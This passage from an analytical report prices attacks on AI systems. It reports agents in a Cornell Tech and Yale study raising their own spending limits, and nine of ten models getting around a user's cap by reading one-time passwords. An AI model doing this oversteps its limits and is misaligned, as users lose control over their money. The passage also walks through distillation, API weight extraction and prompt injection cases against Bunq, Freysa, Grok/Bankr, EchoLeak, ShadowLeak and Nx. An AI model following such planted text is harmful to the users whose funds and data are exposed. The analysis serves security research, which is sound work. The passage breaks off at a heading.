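A fairer comparison is between the cost of the traffic and the cost of the copier's own model. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, about 28% as many as GPT-4. At GPT-4's cost per operation, that would be about $22 million, and probably less on newer chips. Moonshot's questions to Claude would have added 4% at most, and the copier still has to pay for the training.

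### How much the copy inherits

A narrow skill seems to be much cheaper to copy than broad ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples and 4 billion tokens to distil its R1 model into versions of Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of maths problems and 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while the largest Qwen2.5 copy scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest copy scored 83.9% in maths but only 33.8% in science, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

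The newsletter's rough guess is that distillation could make a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" smaller without closing it. If "several" means four, a rival could nearly match a $1 billion model for about $250 million. The most it should pay for stolen weights would then fall by up to three quarters, though it might pay somewhat more because the original is better.

Kimi K2.5 is roughly consistent with this guess. Epoch AI gives it almost the same overall score as GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and took about 11 times as much computing power to train. If the computing power needed to match a model falls fourfold a year, six months of ordinary progress explains a factor of about two, leaving a factor of nearly six. Distillation may account for some of that, as may Moonshot's own research or training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI also labels its estimate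 of GPT-5's training compute speculative.

Lambert is more sceptical. He worked on Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on other models' outputs, so he has first-hand experience of the practice and some interest in defending it. He says that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Copied answers give a model a starting point in a new subject, but most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and learns from its own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. He therefore expects distillation to matter less over time.

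He also calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which may be too dismissive. By his own token counts, the exchanges total 1.5–3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion used to train the R1 copies, although that training used more than five times as many examples.

Anthropic, by contrast, says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and uses the campaigns to argue for them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, counts against Anthropic's claim about the companies' progress. Interconnects ranks it close to the best American models and says distillation contributed a relatively small amount at most. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so Moonshot had little time to distill it.

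Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company. The scale of the campaigns suggests that the companies found it useful, but at these prices even a small benefit would have made it worth doing.

### What the accused companies and governments did

CNN asked all three companies to comment on Anthropic's accusations but reported no reply (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). DeepSeek also hadn't commented publicly on a similar accusation OpenAI made earlier that month. China's government has rejected such claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics also call the American companies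 hypocritical. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse those companies of training on other people's work without permission.

The White House sided with the American companies in memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memorandum's author, science adviser Michael Kratsios, on the use of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks that expose proprietary information. But Kratsios also wrote that the copiers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This supports treating distillation as a partial substitute for stolen weights.

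NSTM-4 promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop defences, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposes no penalty. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies that copy models and authorise sanctions against them. Just Security argues that only government action can change the incentives, since the copiers gain a lot and risk little. In the payoff formula, sanctions would raise the expected penalty, q times F, which is currently close to zero for a company in Beijing.

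On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Anthropic separately named seven (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Blocking distillation completely would be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers now purchase logs of conversations that other people had with the models through legitimate accounts. A company that only buys logs never has to send the provider a suspicious prompt. Interconnected expects that permanently cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback for some Chinese companies, mostly the smaller independent ones. Making distillation harder also raises the price a thief could ask for the weights, because the substitute becomes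 more expensive.

### Recovering weights by queries

Distillation imitates a model's behavior, but researchers have also recovered some of a model's actual weights by querying it. In 2024 they did this to commercial models for very little money.

A language model's last step turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a table of weights, W:

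**scores = W × internal list**

The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h, so the scores can't vary freely. Every set of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns, however many prompts someone sends. Counting the patterns reveals h. The patterns also reveal W, apart from a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the scores. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the count levelled off once the researchers had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts.

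In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

The last layer is a small part of a model. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer contains 131 million numbers, or about 1.9% of the total. For the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. A thief couldn't run either model with the last layer alone, and paying for more queries wouldn't reveal the other layers. The method also relied on a feature that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see some of the resulting probabilities. After hearing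 from the researchers, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

Another result came closer to copying a whole product, though a much simpler one. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) collected the outputs of OpenAI's and Cohere's best embedding models for up to 8.7 million pieces of text, and trained their own models to give the same outputs. They estimated that the queries cost $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere, and the total cost was under $300.

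On searches similar to the training material, the larger copy of Cohere's model did slightly better than the original and the copy of OpenAI's did slightly worse. Across a wider range of subjects, both copies scored about 11% lower. Tamber and colleagues suggested some defences, but an embedding model is unusually easy to copy because its full output is the product. The seller can't hide that output the way OpenAI hides a model's reasoning.

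Neither result shows what it would cost to copy a leading language model today, because the first recovered too little of the model and the second copied a much smaller kind of model.

### Waiting for an open-weight model

The cheapest alternative is to wait for someone to release an equally good model for free. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months. The gap in the May 2026 analysis, measured by Epoch's overall score, was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

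The lag in hacking ability is probably longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks but was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Its internal tests in 2025 showed lags of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

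A stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until an equally good open-weight model appears:

**useful lead = open-weight lag − age of the model when stolen − time to get it running**

The table assumes that a thief copies the weights two months after the model's release and needs another month to get it running.

| What the thief wants | Open-weight lag | Useful lead |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, October 2025) | 3 months | None |
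| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months | 1 month |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | 1 month |
| Attacks on whole networks (AISI) | 7 months | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |

This undermines the valuations of weights given earlier. The invented example that valued a stolen model at $100 million assumed an eight-month lead. With a one-month lead, the model would be worth $12.5 million. The replacement-cost rule can also overstate a model's value. It values a $1 billion model at $630 million after four months, but nobody should pay that if an equally good model is free by then. A thief who took six months to smuggle out a newly released model would usually have done better to wait for a free equivalent.

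Stealing a model before its release is worth more, because the thief's lead then includes the time left until release. If the thief takes the weights two months early, the four-month lag gives a lead of five months instead of one. An intruder who keeps access and copies every new model could stay ahead indefinitely, so lasting access to a company's network may be worth much more than any one set of weights.

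The option of waiting for open-weight models to catch up also limits the price of a jailbreak. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models, and 100 million tokens from DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost only about $1.19. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. A hacker who can do that with a freely available model has no use for a jailbreak unless a closed model would do it much better or more cheaply.

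However, the lag may be longer than the benchmarks suggest. Interconnects says the way Chinese companies approach benchmarks makes their models look slightly closer to the leaders than they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release, but says GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do real coding work. A stolen model keeps its value for longer if the first useful substitute arrives months after the first model with a similar benchmark score.

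Open-weight models can also substitute for stolen ones only as long as companies keep releasing them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has gone back and forth between open and closed releases. If the leading open-weight companies stopped publishing their models, stolen weights might no longer become worthless within four months.

### When only the newest model will do

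An average lag is least useful when a closed model improves suddenly. AISI says its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, which tests models for the US government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

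Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) draws a different lesson from Kimi K3. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. But good scores on other benchmarks don't show that Kimi K3 had caught up in those capabilities, so Amodei may still have been right.

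Distillation is a poor substitute in these cases too, because a rival has to be able to query the model, and companies can keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to approved customers. When copiers have access, they want the latest version. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

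Some uses depend on being ahead of an opponent. A spy agency that searches for zero-days with a seven-month-old model will mostly find flaws that the software vendor could already have found and fixed with a newer one. A free model might be almost useless for this, even if it writes software and answers science questions well.

Such a buyer would also pay for speed. Suppose a lead in hacking ability is worth $30 million a month to an agency (an invented figure) and open-weight models catch up seven months after a model's release. An agency that stole the model two months after release and had it running a month later would get four months of lead, worth $120 million. Getting it running two months sooner would add $60 million, enough to cover several of the most expensive phone exploits that brokers advertise.

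## How much can be taken through an AI agent?

Attackers can use a free open-weight model instead of stealing one, but they have no such substitute for access to somebody else's email or bank account. Prompt injection can give them that access if an AI agent already has it. The same hidden instruction might be worth nothing against an agent that only summarises web pages but thousands of dollars against one that pays invoices. Whoever deploys the agent therefore sets much of the attack's value by deciding what the agent may read, spend or change.

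*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a flaw in the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with hostile text in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read that text and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Reaching 10,000 customers this way would cost €200. The attacker would still have had to trick each customer, because the attack delivered only a message. If the assistant had been able to make transfers by itself, the attacker could have gained much more from the same payments.

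### From hostile text to money

The attacker has to put text where an agent will read it, and the agent has to follow it. The agent also needs permission to do something that helps the attacker, such as sending money or data to a place the attacker controls. Stolen data then needs a use or a buyer, and a stolen payment has to survive attempts to reverse it. For agents, the income part of the payoff formula becomes:

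**takings = agents reached × success rate × value accessible per agent × share that can be cashed**

An attacker gains what they take, minus the cost of the attack and the expected penalty. The accessible value is what the agent can hand over without anyone's approval, which may be much less than its user owns. If a user has $20,000 in the bank but their agent can spend only $50, the accessible value is $50, provided the agent can't raise its own limit.

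### An open price for persuading an agent

In November 2024 the developers of a game called Freysa gave an AI agent control of a prize and charged the public to try to talk it into paying out. They instructed the agent never to release the money. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. After 482 messages from 195 players, one player convinced the agent that its command for paying out money was for accepting donations, and won $47,316.

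Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* describes the game as effectively a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. The code and the agent's instructions were public, so players could study them before paying. The last message cost about $449, so it was worth sending only if the player had at least a 0.95% chance of winning. Only one of the 482 messages succeeded, a rate of 0.2%, so a message with an average chance of winning would not have been worth sending at that price.

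The winner received 47 to 95 times what 0DIN offers for an ordinary jailbreak, because this model controlled a pot of money. The size of the pot depended on the developers' rules. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the developers lowered the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20 for the second game, and the prize was only $12,920. The third game paid $20,843 to a player who got the agent to say "I love you".

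These prizes are a high estimate of what a thief would make, because the winners were allowed to keep all the money and risked no punishment.

### Losses from crypto agents

Cryptocurrency should be the easiest thing to steal through an agent, because no bank can reverse the transfer. But many thefts reported as agent exploits had other causes.

| Date | Target | Reported loss | Was it prompt injection? |
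|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AIXBT, a market-commentary bot | about $106,000 | Probably not; an intruder used its control panel |
| February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent | about $250,000 | Disputed |
| 2026 | Step Finance | $40 million | Not shown; attackers compromised executives' devices |
| April 2026 | Drift, a trading platform | $280 million | No; attackers tricked people into approving transfers |
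| 4 May 2026 | Grok's wallet at Bankr | $150,000–200,000 | Yes |
| 19 May 2026 | 14 wallets at Bankr | Total unconfirmed | Suspected |
| June 2026 | A ChatGPT user | about $2.1 million | Not shown; he approved the transfer on a fake site |

Prompt injection may not explain the Step Finance and Drift losses, although Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* treats them as the same kind of failure as the Grok theft. Counting them would make prompt injection look enormously profitable. Fortune (2026) reports that Drift's attackers tricked its security council into approving transactions weeks in advance. *AI Agents Expose Critical Crypto Wallet Security Gaps* blames the Step Finance loss on agents with too many permissions, but it also says the attackers had compromised executives' devices, so they may not have needed prompt injection.

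The AIXBT case is similar. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) mentions malicious prompting, but the bot's maintainer denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an intruder got into the bot's dashboard and queued two instructions to transfer funds, so the agent was working as designed when it followed them.

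The Lobstar Wilde case is harder to classify because two sources explain it differently. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* describes an agent that sent about $250,000 to a stranger who had posted a sob story, while Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* attributes the transfer to a coding error. Both could be right if the story persuaded the agent to send some money and a coding error caused it to send all it had.

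The largest loss clearly caused by prompt injection appears to be the theft from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr's bot carries out trades that people request in posts on X, and Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to CryptoSlate's reconstruction in *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, someone posted a payment instruction in Morse code, Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order. The bot sent 3 billion tokens of DRB, a small cryptocurrency, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

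An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the bot. The attacker may also have increased the amount that could be taken. Live Bitcoin News says Grok's wallet received a free membership token before the theft, and CryptoSlate's review indicates that this membership expanded the wallet's transfer rights.

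The attacker kept much less than the headline figure. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money came back, and AMBCrypto cites estimates of up to 88%, returned under public pressure. That leaves the attacker with between $18,000 and $40,000. ThreatCluster's *AI Prompt Injection Attack Drains $200K from Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker's selling temporarily pushed the price down by 40%, so the tokens might not have fetched their full price even if nothing had been returned.

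The second Bankr attack may have taken more than the first. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker and thought prompt injection was part of the method. One victim saw no sign that anyone had logged in to his account, so Bitcoinist suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys (the secret codes that control a wallet) some other way. Bankr said malware was also possible and promised to repay its users. If investigators confirm prompt injection, this theft could replace the first as the largest.

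The ChatGPT user's loss was larger than either, but it was ordinary phishing apart from the source of the link. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave him the address of a fake exchange, where he approved unlimited spending. Nothing in the article shows that an attacker had planted instructions for ChatGPT.

### Email, passwords and coding agents

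EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that one email from an outsider could make Copilot retrieve other material and send it where the attacker could see it, without the victim clicking anything. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind, though it was a demonstration by researchers on a real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

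Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures what the data would be worth to a thief. The $10,000 to $75,000 that i-Soon charged per email inbox is a better guide to what one particular person's messages are worth to a spy, but most inboxes have no such buyer.

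A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security software might not have detected the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. That gap left a long time for secret attacks on valuable inboxes, although there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

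Passwords can be worth more money to an attacker than messages. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes how Zenity Labs used malicious calendar invitations to make a browser agent leak local files and logins from the password manager 1Password. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that researchers also got business agents from Microsoft and Salesforce to leak company data through public forms. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. These cases show what an attacker could have taken, but none shows that anyone made money.

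Coding agents are attractive targets because they run on developers' computers, where people keep cloud logins and API keys. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The code looked for AI coding tools on the developer's machine and prompted them to search it for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers' code was already running on those machines, so the AI tools made the search easier but didn't provide the access. ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, says prompt injection attacks hit more than 90 organisations in 2025 and that attackers stole credentials and cryptocurrency. It gives no total for the thefts.

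Credentials vary widely in value. Okta found one working AI key for every 245 infected machines in its free sample. Suppose an attacker hijacks coding agents on 1,000 developers' computers, and those computers hold working keys ten times as often as the machines in Okta's sample. The attacker would get about 40 keys. If each had a $100 cap, reselling access to all 40 at a 90% discount would bring in $400, compared with $90,000 from the single company key in the earlier example. An attacker might therefore earn almost nothing from most hijacked coding agents and still profit from one.

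### An email assistant and a payment agent

For both agents, the table uses the closed-source success rate of 0.625% from the study of injections on real web pages. For the email assistant, the share cashed is 3%, the same as for Symantec's batch of stolen bank logins. The other inputs are invented.

| | Email assistant | Payment agent, $50 limit | Payment agent, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
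| Success rate | 0.625% | 0.625% | 0.625% |
| Value accessible per agent | $200 | $50 | $3,000 |
| Share that can be cashed | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| Takings | $3,750 | about $1,560 | $93,750 |
| Takings if half the attacks succeed | $300,000 | $125,000 | $7.5 million |

If the attack cost $5,000 to develop and run, the attacker would lose money on the email assistant and on the payment agent with a limit. Removing the payment agent's limit would turn the loss into a profit of almost $89,000, with the same attack text and success rate. With a $50 limit that resets every day, an attacker who went unnoticed for 30 days could still take $1,500 from each hijacked agent, half of what they could take with no limit.

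A spy who wants one inbox cares less about the average than about the chance of getting into that inbox. At the 0.625% rate, a hundred emails would give about a 47% chance of at least one success, with an expected value of $4,700 to $35,000 at i-Soon's prices. But attacks were detected in about a quarter of the same study's trials. At that rate, the chance of sending even ten emails without detection is under 6%. The spy would need a much better attack than those the study found on the web.

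The last row of the table is plausible. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale connected ten models to a digital wallet and an email account. HeadTopics' *วิจัย AI Agent ขยายวงเงินคริปโตเอง 9 ใน 10 รุ่นไม่ปลอดภัย* reports that a hostile email got five of them to change the spending limit and send money to the attacker, though the user had asked only for a summary. This suggests that an attack written for a particular kind of agent can have a success rate far above 0.625%, though it doesn't mean that half of all attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

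The study also found that agents may bypass a spending limit even without an attacker. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten models got around a cap set by their user to finish the task when they could read the one-time passwords sent to the user's email. The amount accessible through those agents was therefore the wallet's full balance, regardless of the cap. The researchers' remedy is a phone app, which the agent can't access, where a person has to approve each payment by touch.

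### More authority against better controls

The case that injection will become the most profitable attack on AI rests on how cheaply it scales. An attacker can send one message to thousands of agents, and each new permission a deployer grants raises the message's value at no cost to the attacker. Filters are unlikely to remove the problem. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, as saying that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools aimed at agents.

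This claim is probably most plausible for agents that pay companies' bills. Suppose an attacker sends a false $10,000 invoice to each of 200 companies whose agents can pay up to that amount without asking a person. If 10% of the agents pay and the attacker keeps half the money, the attacker makes $100,000, slightly more than the reseller made from the stolen key. If only 1% pay, the attacker makes $10,000.

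So far the actual gains have been small. The Grok attacker kept less than half of what the hypothetical key brought in. Fortune (2026) reports 207 attacks on cryptocurrency holders and companies in six months, with total losses of about $972 million, or an average of $4.7 million per attack. Even before the refunds, the Grok theft was about 0.02% of that total, so someone who wants to steal cryptocurrency still has better options than exploiting an AI agent.

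People who expect gains to stay small point to approvals, limits and reversible payments. Bankr already offered a list of permitted recipients and a read-only mode, either of which could have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet. Banks have a reason to use such controls because they remain accountable when their agents fail. Reversing payments also works well against theft from bank accounts, as the shortage of money mules showed, but it doesn't help a company whose documents have leaked.

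Approvals protect less than this argument assumes. Drift lost $280 million through transactions that its security council had approved, and the ChatGPT user lost $2.1 million by approving a transfer himself. A person who has to confirm dozens of payments a day for an agent may well stop reading them. Companies also remove controls that get in their way, as many do with spending caps on API keys, or lose them by accident, as Bankr did.

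Losses so far have been small, but they don't show whether controls work, because deployers have given few agents authority over much money. The most useful figure would be the amount attackers keep for every $1 million that agents can spend without approval. If that amount falls as agents gain authority, controls are keeping up. If it holds steady, attackers' total gains will grow as agents are used more, and prompt injection could overtake stolen access as a source of income.

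Nobody publishes a figure for how much can be taken through an AI agent. Banks and wallet companies could supply most of it by recording which fraud losses began with text that an agent read, how much the agent could have spent, and how much the victim got back. They would have to separate those cases from stolen passwords and phishing, because a single misclassified theft the size of Step Finance's would exceed 200 thefts the size of Grok's combined. Data on leaks would have to come from other sources, such as the prices criminals pay for documents and logins taken through agents.

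## Do attackers follow these incentives?

The payoff formula predicts that attackers use the cheapest method that works and skip unprofitable attacks. Criminals mostly behave this way. The prediction is less accurate for spies, people who publish jailbreaks for free and, since July 2026, some AI agents.

### Old tricks and new research

Much research on attacking AI assumes that attackers compute gradients, which show how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Attackers can use gradients to find a small edit that makes a malware detector pass a malicious file. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use much simpler tactics.

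Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They also got data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found decades-old tricks. This sample can't rule out gradient attacks, because the detector would have confidently passed any page that fooled it completely, and nobody would have looked at that page. They concede that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

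A 2021 contest suggests why attackers prefer simple tricks. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, in as few tries as possible. The winners needed 320 tries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal who pays for labour might well prefer the faster method. Yet of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

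Later papers have mostly repeated the claim without testing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers might use trial and error instead of gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the 2022 paper when noting the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

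Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has newer evidence on a related question, how inventive attackers are when AI helps them. Most of the malware they developed with AI used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing examples. Less than 2.5% used techniques with at most one known example. But the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), before AI models began finding serious flaws in large numbers.

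Distillation is an exception to the gap between research and practice. Researchers studied it first, and American AI companies later accused rivals of using it. Because distillation is so cheap, the formula predicts that it will spread.

### The cheapest way in

As Ellis argued, criminals care little how they get into a company's network. If passwords get harder to steal, for example, they can phone an employee and pretend to be the IT department. The table shows how attackers first got in, according to Verizon's study of more than 22,000 breaches and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which covers the company's investigations in 2025. Pesoli and colleagues give the figures from the previous editions, and SecurityWeek gives those for cloud break-ins.

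| First way in | Verizon, 2025 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition | Mandiant, 2024 cases | Mandiant, 2025 cases | Mandiant, 2025 cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 20% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% | not given | 16% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 16% | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Voice phishing | not given | not given | not given | 11% | 23% |

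Attackers may still rarely need to buy exploits, although the exploit figures seem to suggest otherwise. An exploit for a flaw with a published fix can cost almost nothing, and companies have become slower to install fixes. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers think slow patching explains more of the rise in exploitation than AI does. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, but one zero-day can work against many companies, so the count doesn't show how many breaches needed one.

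Verizon's jump from 20% to 31% may partly reflect a change in which organizations contributed data, since Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors and Mandiant's figure barely moved. The 13% figure for stolen credentials understates their role because it covers only the first step of a breach. Passwork, citing Verizon, says attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

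Email phishing has fallen and voice phishing has risen, so attackers seem to be switching from one to the other. Mandiant says automated defences are much worse at stopping a live conversation than an email.

The cloud column is probably the best guide for hosted AI models, because most customers reach them through cloud accounts. Exploits started only 6% of the cloud break-ins, which fits the earlier point that a provider can fix its own servers without waiting for customers. However, two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing, so the shares could change quickly if either stopped.

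Ransomware allows a rough test of the profit motive. Verizon found that 69% of victims didn't pay and that the median ransom was $139,875. In the 2021 ransomware model described earlier, 56% of victims paid, and the break-even ransom, counting failed attacks, was about $13,900. At Verizon's 31% payment rate, it rises to about $25,000. The median ransom is more than five times that, so it isn't surprising that ransomware grew from 44% to 48% of breaches even as fewer victims paid.

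Forum prices now cover less of the trade in access to hacked systems. The median time between one group breaking in and another taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks groups increasingly work together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. The access still for sale may be what no partner wanted. If so, its price understates what good access is worth.

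### Attacks that never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users seem to escape harm each year despite poor security. They argued that an attack on a large population has to make money on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

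*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* extends this to attackers who pick their victims. Such an attacker needs a visible clue that separates profitable targets from the rest. When profitable targets are rare, the clue has to be more common among them by roughly this factor:

**required factor = share of attacks that must pay ÷ share of targets that are profitable**

Suppose it costs $100 to research a company and write a prompt injection for its payment agent, and a success brings in $10,000. To break even, the attacker needs one attack in 100 to succeed. If only one company in 5,000 has an agent that would make the payment, the attacker needs a clue that is about 50 times as common among those companies as among others. An outsider usually can't see an agent's spending limit, so there may be no such clue, in which case the vulnerable agents go unattacked. But if one company in 100 had such an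 agent, the attacker could break even by choosing companies at random.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value that is visible and concentrated in a few places. Everyone knows which leading AI companies hold the best models' weights, so these companies can't hide among less valuable targets, and a thief doesn't have to search for them.

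### Status, espionage and sabotage

A criminal has to turn access into money, but for other attackers access may be enough. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that a few screenshots will satisfy someone who only wants acknowledgment. The German student who wrote the Sasser worm reportedly wanted recognition as a programmer, according to *AI Attack Slop*, and a security company later hired him.

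People who publish jailbreaks can gain a reputation in the same way, but only if others see their work. Giving a jailbreak away may therefore be worth more to them than selling it, particularly if it would sell for only a few hundred dollars.

Espionage is a much more common motive in some industries than in others. Verizon lists it as a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, 33% in public administration and 16% in the information sector, but only 3% in finance. An estimate based on criminal profits should therefore work better for a bank than for a power company. An AI company whose model weights interest foreign states needs a separate estimate for espionage. Mandiant says espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

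The gain from sabotage is even harder to price because the attacker benefits from the damage itself. A state might pay for each month it delays a rival's AI programme, though it receives nothing it could sell. Some of the espionage at utilities may also be preparation for sabotage, since an intruder who has studied a power company's network could later disrupt it.

If better security makes one company too expensive to attack, a criminal can choose another. A spy who needs that company's secrets has to find another way in, so the same security may only raise the spy's costs.

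### The breach of Hugging Face

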